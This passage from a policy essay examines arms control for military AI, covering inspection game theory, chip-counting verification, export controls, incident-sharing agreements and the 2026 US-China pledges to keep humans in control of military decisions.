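If B holds back, A scores 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A scores 1 by building and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by building in either case, and so does B. They both build and score 1, although they would each have scored 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

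Now suppose the two states agree to hold back, and inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of catching a state that cheats early enough for the other to build its own network. A state that cheats scores 1 if caught and 4 if not, for an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, which is less than the 3 it would score by complying. Cheating scores less than complying on average as long as inspectors would catch more than a third of cases. If cheating without being caught scored 10 instead of 4, inspectors would have to catch more than about 78 per cent.

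Even with inspection, however, both states will build if each is sure that the other will cheat. A state that complies while its rival cheats scores 0.8 on average, slightly less than the 1 it would score by cheating too.

The agreement holds because each side knows that if it cheats, the other will stop complying. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) cites a study of 48 wars between states in which one side's violations of the laws of war almost always led to violations by the other. Such restraint can also collapse by accident. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain avoided bombing each other's cities, until German bombers flew off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler responded with the Blitz. A faulty drone could end an agreement on drones in the same way.

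### What could states limit?

Scharre and Lamberth (2022) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but that states might agree to limit particular uses. Some limits would be much easier to check than others.

| Possible limit | What an inspector could see | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers or deployment areas of autonomous weapons | The vehicles, their size and weapons, and where they are based | Whether software or a remote operator controls them |
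| AI attacks on nuclear command systems | Almost nothing in advance, though the victim might later find an intrusion | The attack software, who used it and whether it contained AI |
| Tracking of missile submarines | Ships, drones and some sensors in an agreed area | Small seabed sensors, and the software that combines their data |
| Combat units without soldiers | Whether soldiers take part in exercises | Whether soldiers would go along in a war |
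| Computing power behind the most capable AI models | Large data centres and, on site, the number of chips | Small or disguised data centres, and often what the chips are doing |

Lamberth and Scharre suggest restricting weapons by features that inspectors can see, even if the worry is the software. To prevent swarms of small drones that hunt people, for example, states could ban all small armed drones, including those flown by remote control. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles because nobody could easily check which ones carried nuclear warheads. But such a ban also covers weapons that nobody was worried about. Ukraine, for example, would be very unlikely to give up its small remote-controlled drones.

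Limits on uncrewed submarines would be similarly hard to check. In 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues described BlueWhale, an Israeli uncrewed submarine that can hunt other submarines for two to four weeks at a time. They also noted that Tianjin's city government promotes dozens of underwater vehicles as suitable for both civilian and military work. An inspector could not tell from a vehicle's hull whether it was mapping the seabed or following a submarine. Two states could instead keep all uncrewed vehicles out of certain waters. These areas would have to be very large, because a small one would show the rival where to look for submarines.

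Simmons-Edler and colleagues favour a rule that soldiers must accompany autonomous weapons. Inspectors could partly check compliance by using satellites and observing exercises to see whether soldiers were present, but a government could send ten soldiers with 1,000 robots and claim to have complied. The rule would need a minimum ratio of soldiers to robots, and the rival would have to believe that the government would keep to that ratio in a war.

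Limits on attacks against nuclear command systems are the hardest to check. Colin Kahl, replying to Sisson, proposes that the United States and China promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. Inspectors would have nothing to count. A state could watch its own networks for intruders, but finding none would not prove compliance, because the intruders might be well hidden.

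### Two things an inspector cannot tell apart

Kahl calls the underlying difficulty a "double-distinguishability problem". Military AI is hard to tell from civilian AI. For example, a bank and an army's cyber unit may use the same program to find weaknesses in computer networks. Military equipment that contains AI is also hard to tell from military equipment without it.

Inspectors could open a drone and read its software. Lamberth and Scharre point out that its owner could change the software after the inspectors left, which is much quicker than building another missile. Devices fitted to the drone could report every change, but a routine update just before a crisis might look like preparation for an attack. Engineers could also build the permitted program permanently into the hardware, which would make the drone easier to check but prevent its owner from correcting faults that appeared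 later.

An inspection thorough enough to verify compliance may also reveal military secrets. Suppose a drone's software contains a list of the radars it can recognise. An inspector who reads the software to confirm that the drone has no autonomous attack mode also learns which radars it will miss. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who see this trade-off as an important obstacle to arms control in general. A state that intends to comply may still refuse inspection, and its rival cannot easily tell whether the refusal hides cheating.

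Inspectors have sometimes found a measurement that shows whether a weapon is banned and reveals nothing else. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off, without dismantling the missiles. Nobody has an equivalent test for software that would show whether a drone can choose its own targets and reveal nothing else.

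### Counting chips

Much recent research on verification concerns computing power, because developers train the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips, which are physical objects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a state uses these chips. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Baker and colleagues think any of the six could verify compliance if fully developed, but that states could probably get around the technical ones until much more research is done. Whistleblowers and interviews could help sooner, though their value depends on how loyal the staff are and how well they can lie.

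Some checks could begin now. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They think such access can often replace technology that does not yet exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also considers inspections feasible today, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

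Scher and Thiergart also discuss a method that would keep the code secret. Inspectors could make sure that each group of, say, 128 chips had only a slow connection to anything outside the group. The chips could still send out a chatbot's text but could not exchange data with thousands of others fast enough to train a large model efficiently. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, without requiring the two states to trust the same chips.

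All of this helps only if inspectors know where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be to become hard to find, measuring size in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip.

| Size in H100s | Power | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, which satellites can usually spot |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Very little, because hospitals and supermarkets have similar cooling |
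| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Almost nothing, because it fits in a 12-metre container |

These estimates assume that nobody is hiding data centres. If a government disguised its data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the rest can be traced too, but that about a million chips might still be missing. They are more optimistic about new chips, because only a few companies can make them and inspectors could follow each one from the factory.

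Counting chips is a much better check on large models than on most weapons. Baker and colleagues list limits on military models among the rules states might verify, but acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for a narrow military task. Suppose inspectors can account for 98 per cent of the work done by 5,000 chips over three months. The missing 2 per cent equals 300 chips running for a month, which is probably enough to train software that recognises missile launchers in satellite images.

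### Lessons from nuclear weapons

In a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Fujimoto and Benz argue that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before but is not ready for AI, and that AI researchers must take a leading role in preparing it. Nobody can yet verify whether an advanced model will make a decision that leads to catastrophic escalation. Two governments could therefore sign an agreement in good faith and still be unable to guarantee how their own systems would behave.

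One of their proposals would limit computing power for military AI only, sparing civilian research. It assumes that computing power is more closely tied to danger in military AI than in AI generally, a hypothesis they want researchers to test. This could be true of models that plan whole campaigns, but it seems doubtful for drones, which can find targets with modest chips. A limit on military computing would also raise Kahl's problem again, since inspectors would have to know which data centres were doing military work.

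Fujimoto and Benz take the case against their position seriously. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. They blame the large number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the civilian uses of most of the research. All three apply to AI, which is also easier to copy. Even nuclear arms control is in trouble, as New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

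In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, Maas (2019) finds the nuclear record more encouraging. Two of the three lessons the paper draws from it are that norms can slow or reverse the spread of a weapon once institutions support them, and that organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control. This last point supports Fujimoto and Benz, who cite the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists worked to reduce the role of nuclear arms in international politics.

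Maas also warns of "normal accidents", which arise when the parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody foresaw. Maas expects many military uses of AI to remain prone to them, and concludes that assurances of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate. An agreement between rivals would therefore need a procedure for handling accidents, or the first one might end the agreement, as the stray bombs did in 1940.

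McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, reports that some people consider the nuclear comparison a distraction from what is new about AI. The comparison fits advanced chips better than trained models. Few producers can make advanced chips and inspectors can count them, as with enriched uranium, but a trained model is a file that somebody can copy in minutes. Private companies also lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons, so a treaty would have to bind companies that took no part in negotiating it.

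### Export controls

A state can also try to limit its rival without an agreement. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argued in 2024 that such controls cannot stop the spread of autonomous weapons. Their example was the V-BAT, a drone that can fly in autonomous swarms. Its maker listed a computer module that performs 100 trillion operations per second (TOPS), well below the American export threshold they cited of 4,800 TOPS.

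The gap is smaller than that. The threshold in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) is measured in total processing performance, which also accounts for the number of bits in each number. The module's 100 TOPS are for 8-bit numbers, so its score is at most about 800, one-sixth of the threshold, and the control still does not apply. Russia's Lancet drone also carries a small Nvidia module, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues expected China to be able to make its own equivalent of the V-BAT's module soon.

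American rules have since become looser in some ways and stricter in others. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China, and officials now consider each case. The conditions include a ban on military use and a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. In May, the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified that Chinese companies' foreign branches need licences too.

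A rule that took effect on 19 November covers chips that Chinese companies use remotely. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers anywhere need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides such companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is roughly 760 H100s, or at least 15,000 of the V-BAT's modules. The rule is clearly aimed at large models, not drones. But 760 chips are far fewer than satellites can reliably detect, so officials will depend heavily on sales records and what data centres know about their customers.

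Controls on large models are easier to justify than controls on drone chips. Lamberth and Scharre point out that these controls can work even if some chips are smuggled, because a few hundred chips are not enough to train a leading model. Such models could help an army plan operations, attack computer networks or combine intelligence about a rival's missiles. Simmons-Edler and colleagues urge researchers to keep large general-purpose models out of weapons, warning that they would probably make it easier to build weapons that can operate without soldiers nearby. Controls on large models might therefore delay those weapons, even if they have no effect on today's drones.

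The delay may not last. Using a trained model takes much less computing power than training it, and people can steal a trained model or leak it, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. Training also becomes more efficient. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing power needed to reach a given score on one image-recognition test halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, a roughly 4,000-fold reduction overall. They suggested that chip controls might need matching controls on trained models. The November rule instead formally removed an export category for model weights, the numerical settings that make up a trained model. If small clusters become powerful enough, states may have to limit research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such limits, including methods for finding secret projects.

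The United States can impose export controls without China's consent or inspectors on Chinese soil. But the controls limit only the buyer and leave the United States free to build what it likes. In the game's terms, Washington is trying to score 4 and leave its rival with 0, which gives the rival a strong reason to smuggle chips and develop its own. As a compromise, Baker and colleagues suggest verifying how buyers use exported chips, which could let the United States sell more of them for civilian work and still prevent military use.

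Fujimoto and Benz also mention a harsher approach, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI. This would not need a treaty either. It is meant to prevent war, but an attack on a data centre could start one.

### Are partial limits worth having?

Critics of arms control doubt that any of these limits is attainable or useful. Some critics cited by Fujimoto and Benz think arms control exposes a state's weaknesses or cannot change the conflicting interests that make states enemies. Others argue that successful arms control can make war more likely by upsetting a balance of power that restrained both sides. Lamberth and Scharre add that states seldom give up weapons they consider especially valuable, and many armed forces expect AI to transform war. The limits that would matter most in a nuclear crisis, such as a ban on attacking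 command systems, are also among the hardest to check.

These are good reasons not to expect a comprehensive treaty, but they do not rule out narrower agreements. Kahl argues that the path to agreement is difficult but not hopeless. The SALT agreements limited American and Soviet nuclear forces even though each side relied on its own intelligence to check the other's compliance. But progress can be slow. Lamberth and Scharre count more than 15 arms control meetings among leading military powers between 1868 and 1938, with modest results.

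Even an imperfect limit can make a first strike less attractive. In the earlier example of 100 mobile launchers, reducing the attacker's chance of destroying each one from 99 to 90 per cent would raise the average number of survivors from one to ten. An agreement that kept most tracking drones away from the launchers might make that difference, even if the rival secretly had a few more drones than the agreement allowed.

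A state might trust the agreement too much and stop moving its launchers to save money, which would let a rival that cheated gain far more. Continuing to move them would make a secret tracking network less valuable, so inspectors could catch a smaller share of cheats and still do their job. In the submarine game, reducing the value of a secret network from 10 to 4 lowers the share they must catch from 78 per cent to about 33 per cent.

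## What do confidence-building measures and pledges of human control achieve?

Rivals that cannot agree to limit a weapon may still want to avoid a war that neither chose. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to do this through confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons. For example, arms control might ground a state's missile-tracking drones, while a confidence-building measure would let them fly but might involve the state announcing flights in advance or quickly explaining why a drone had strayed.

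*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists four common kinds of confidence-building measure: sharing information, allowing inspections and observers, setting "rules of the road" for military operations, and limiting how ready forces are or how they operate. The last kind comes close to arms control because it restricts how a military can use its forces. For example, an army that agrees not to hold exercises near a border gives up some freedom to use its tanks, though it keeps all of them.

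In June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders. In 1972, after about five years of negotiation, they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre describe in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS. The agreement regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, gave the two navies ways to tell each other about submarines and ship movements, and provided for regular consultation, but it did not require either navy to give up ships.

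Some of these rules need less policing than limits on weapons, because a state gains little by breaking them. In the submarine game, a state that cheated in secret scored higher than one that complied. But two captains on a collision course both want to miss each other, and if each knows the other will turn right, neither has a reason to turn left. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to announcing which side of the road you will drive on and suggesting that everyone else do the same. The comparison doesn't fit every incident, since a captain who deliberately harasses a rival's ship may gain from it.

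Confidence-building measures have a mixed record. Horowitz now thinks the 1972 agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. The United States and China signed agreements on military encounters in 1998 and 2014, but incidents between their ships and aircraft continued. India and China had several measures for their disputed border, which did not prevent deadly clashes in 2020. But both sides generally avoided firearms, in line with their earlier agreements, and Horowitz and Scharre think this probably kept the death toll down.

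### An incidents agreement for machines

Horowitz and Scharre suggest a similar agreement for autonomous systems, particularly at sea and in the air. States would give notice before sending such systems into disputed areas, follow common rules for encounters, and have a hotline for incidents. They present this and their other proposals as ideas to examine, and set out the drawbacks of each.

One advantage is that other states could see whether a drone was following the rules, even though they could not see its software. If the agreement required drones to stay 500 metres away from foreign warships, a sailor with a rangefinder could check the distance without knowing whether a person or a program was flying the drone.

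Another possible rule is that autonomous systems never shoot first. If every state followed it, no drone would start a fight, provided that each could correctly identify an attack. The border robot described at the start mistook warning shots for an attack and returned fire, as the rule would permit after a real attack. A rule against any autonomous fire in peacetime would be safer, but states would have to accept losing some drones.

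States may also abandon rules that put their forces at a disadvantage. In the First World War, submarines had to surface to follow the existing rules for attacking merchant ships, which exposed them to attack. This led to unrestricted submarine warfare. An army that depends on its drones' speed might likewise ignore an incidents agreement once a war began. Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime.

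States could also mark their autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals. Markings would be easy to fake, though, and even a truthful one might confuse people if the system could switch between modes. Keeping autonomous systems out of certain areas would avoid that problem. But the areas where this would help most are often claimed by two governments, and each may fear that staying out would weaken its claim.

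Several proposals concern testing. States could publish how they test military AI without revealing what particular weapons can do, or they could agree on common testing standards. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that this could help a rival build more effective weapons. Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on the system. Both sides benefit if each tests its border robots better, but a state has little reason to help its rival test a missile tracker.

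### Explaining an accident

In a reply to Sisson, Colin Kahl lists measures that the United States and China could adopt even without a verifiable agreement on weapons. They could begin with a shared classification of failures and incidents, and define terms such as "accidental disruption". They could exchange testing principles and records of procedures, though not code. They could tell each other about peacetime exercises with drone swarms and share the safety lessons afterwards. They could agree on how to communicate when an AI system has unintended effects.

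Kahl also wants the two governments to protect their communication channels. They would promise not to use AI to imitate each other's official communications, and would agree on ways to check that a voice or text message was genuine. Without such checks, a government could mistake a forged threat sent over a hotline for a real one.

The jammed radar example shows what an agreed procedure might add. The ship's government put the chance of an attack at 62 per cent once the jamming started. An apology would not lower this figure if an attacker would be just as likely to send one. But suppose the two states had agreed that a malfunctioning drone must stop jamming and leave by a set route. An attacker who needed the jamming would be reluctant to comply. The percentages for each response in the table below are invented.

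| What the ship's crew sees next | How often it follows a mistake | How often it follows an attack | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| An apology | 90% | 90% | 62% |
| The drone stops jamming and leaves | 90% | 5% | 8% |
| The drone keeps jamming or stays | 10% | 95% | 94% |

The drawback, shown in the last row, is that once a procedure exists, failing to follow it looks suspicious. If the drone had lost its radio link, its owner could not recall it, and an innocent fault would look more like an attack than it would without the procedure. Its makers would therefore have to program it to leave on its own if it lost contact.

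An AI system that enters a computer network cannot withdraw in plain view. In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Sun Chenghao, also replying to Sisson, wants crisis channels to include technical ways of telling a genuine failure from a hostile act. The two sides would have to agree on these before a crisis, since a few minutes is too little time to negotiate what counts as evidence.

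### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* adds that the Chinese officials complained about American export controls on AI chips.

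In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The one-sentence statement took a year of difficult diplomacy, according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), even though neither government had publicly opposed the principle.

After the Geneva talks, the two governments went more than two years without another official dialogue on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls this gap remarkable given the pace of AI development. Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson confirmed (CGTN, *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

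In September, American officials led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the talks continued despite mistrust and accusations of AI theft. Xi visited Washington later that week. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The next exchange was scheduled for no later than November.

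The Chinese account of the same meeting, quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), was more general. It stated that the countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and that AI must remain under human control. Both accounts describe plans for further talks more than they describe rules for behaviour. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

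Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

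Without a text, Bessent's words are the best guide to what the presidents agreed. He described the agreement in three ways, which would have quite different effects. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes all three.

| Bessent's wording | Border robot returns fire by itself | People approve a campaign, then AI picks the targets |
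|---|---|---|
| Humans take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" | Forbidden | Forbidden, unless a person takes part in choosing each target |
| AI is not autonomous in "major military actions" | Probably allowed, because one shot is not a major action | Unclear |
| No major operation is "launched without a human being involved" | Probably allowed | Allowed |

All three would forbid a fully automatic nuclear launch. They differ on the border clashes and drone attacks where armies are more likely to use autonomous weapons. Kahl's list has a clearer rule for some of these cases. It would require a person to authorise any use of weapons when American and Chinese forces meet in peacetime, for example when one side's ships shadow the other's. A robot boat would need that authorisation to return fire, even in a small clash.

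### Does competition have anything to do with it?

Bessent also said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", meaning that the rivalry over AI would not affect it. In the same interview, he said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead and defended the restrictions on chip sales to China.

The claim is largely right for nuclear launch decisions. If China let a machine make its launch decisions, the United States would have good reason to worry but would gain nothing by doing the same. Horowitz and Scharre point out that a state may want strict human control for its own reasons, whether or not it can check what its rival does. A rival that cheated would also gain little, because most states would sign such a pledge only if they already meant to keep humans in charge.

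A pledge covering every military decision would be much harder to protect from competitive pressure. If speed wins battles, as Robert Work fears, both sides would have a reason to interpret the pledge narrowly, perhaps by calling each drone attack a minor action. Hegseth's January strategy shows that this pressure already exists in Washington.

Competition also affects whether the two governments talk and what they talk about. The chip controls came up at Geneva, and Washington tightened them again in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask why Beijing should share information about AI failures with a government trying to slow its AI development. Washington could answer that both countries would suffer from an accidental war. That is a good reason to keep the incident channel open, but the rivalry can still affect it.

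### What a promise of human control leaves out

A promise of human control addresses the danger that a machine will use force without anyone's permission. If every nuclear power kept the 2024 promise, a computer that mistook sunlight on clouds for an attack could not launch missiles in response. Horowitz and Scharre also considered a ban on uncrewed submarines and aircraft that carry nuclear weapons. In 2021, they knew of no state that had deployed one, although Russia had announced the Poseidon underwater drone.

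A pledge of human control would not stop the hunt for a rival's missiles, because people already make the decisions in it. Under such a pledge, a government could also still send machines instead of soldiers, and so risk fewer of its own people's lives by going to war.

The promise might increase the pressure to strike first if a government fears that an enemy could kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. An automated system might reassure those leaders that retaliation would follow anyway, giving them less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning. Horowitz and Scharre accept that giving up such systems could make a frightened state quicker to fire. This does not make automation a good idea, because a false alarm could still set it off. But it suggests that the states with the least secure nuclear forces, which are the most tempted to automate, will be the hardest to persuade.

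Automation bias can weaken the promise of human control even where everyone keeps to its wording. Sun notes that in many systems officially under human control, a person does little more than give formal approval. Suppose a human makes every launch decision, but an AI warning system raises one convincing false alarm every five years. If the officers on duty reject 95 per cent of these alarms, one gets past them about once a century. If they trust the machine too much and reject only 40 per cent, one gets past about every eight years.

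An incident in spring 2026, which CNN's sources said "almost started a war", shows this problem in practice. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, summarises CNN's account. An American military analyst used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the analyst used AI to write a report that circulated in the military. Aircraft were already in the air and personnel were preparing to board the ship when a closer review found the error.

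People took part at every stage, so the operation would have satisfied even the broadest version of the Shenzhen understanding. Human control worked in the end because somebody checked the report, but only very late. A rule that analysts must confirm a chatbot's claims against the original documents would have been more useful here than a promise that a human would give the order. CNN's account relies on unnamed sources. It is hard to know whether boarding the ship would have led to war, but it would at least have given Beijing a reason to think Washington had invented the evidence.

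The proposed incident channel might have helped if the boarding had gone ahead. American officials could have used it to report the error within hours, using a term for AI mistakes that both sides already understood. They would have had to admit that a chatbot had misled their forces, which is easier for a government that has practised such admissions on smaller cases.

### Are modest promises worth having?

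These limits are also part of the case for such pledges, which governments accept because they don't alter the balance of power. CNAS made this argument before the May summit, when it recommended measures that would prevent accidents without unrealistic restrictions on military technology. An agreement by both navies to stop tracking each other's submarines would do more for stability, but each would have to give up something it values.

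Writing shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, Lonergan reaches a similar view of the September proposals. Lonergan thinks they should be judged as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and they have no means of enforcement or verification. They could reduce tension and the risk of accidental escalation, though Lonergan warns that both the technology and the rivalry differ from those of the Cold War.

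Others hope that small agreements will lead to larger ones. The hotline came first, the naval agreement followed nine years later, and in 1975 a conference in Helsinki made confidence-building measures a formal part of European security. This sequence could mean that each success built trust for the next, or simply that leaders who wanted better relations signed several agreements. The American and Chinese record is less encouraging so far, since the 2024 statement did not lead to regular talks. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that China distrusts arms control and has a poor record of keeping its commitments.

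Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) is more hopeful, suggesting that AI in nuclear forces may be a better subject for cooperation than most other questions about AI or nuclear weapons. It argues that armies adopt technology slowly, so an agreement made now could stay relevant for years even though AI changes quickly. It also notes that companies' testing standards are partly public, which makes them easier to cite in an agreement than a secret military programme. The argument about slow adoption is stronger for nuclear command than for drones, whose software an army at war may change every few weeks.

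Researchers from both countries are working on more specific rules. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026), an American and a Chinese author each discuss steps towards agreement on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Agreement between experts does not bind either government, but it lets officials see which ideas the other side might accept before formally proposing them.

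Any pledge between Washington and Beijing also leaves out the other nuclear powers. France and Britain have said, like the United States and China, that they will not let AI make key nuclear decisions, but Perry World House notes that governments have not formally committed to this. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, which called on nuclear-armed states to keep these systems under human control. More than 100 states voted in favour, but the United States and Russia voted against. Washington had endorsed much the same principle with Beijing a year earlier, under a different president, so a state that supports the principle may still reject a wider agreement.

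On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. If it also covered military systems, more countries could learn from each failure. But Horowitz and Scharre point out that governments face less pressure to save face when they talk privately, and an army may find it easier to admit a drone error to one rival than to the whole G20.
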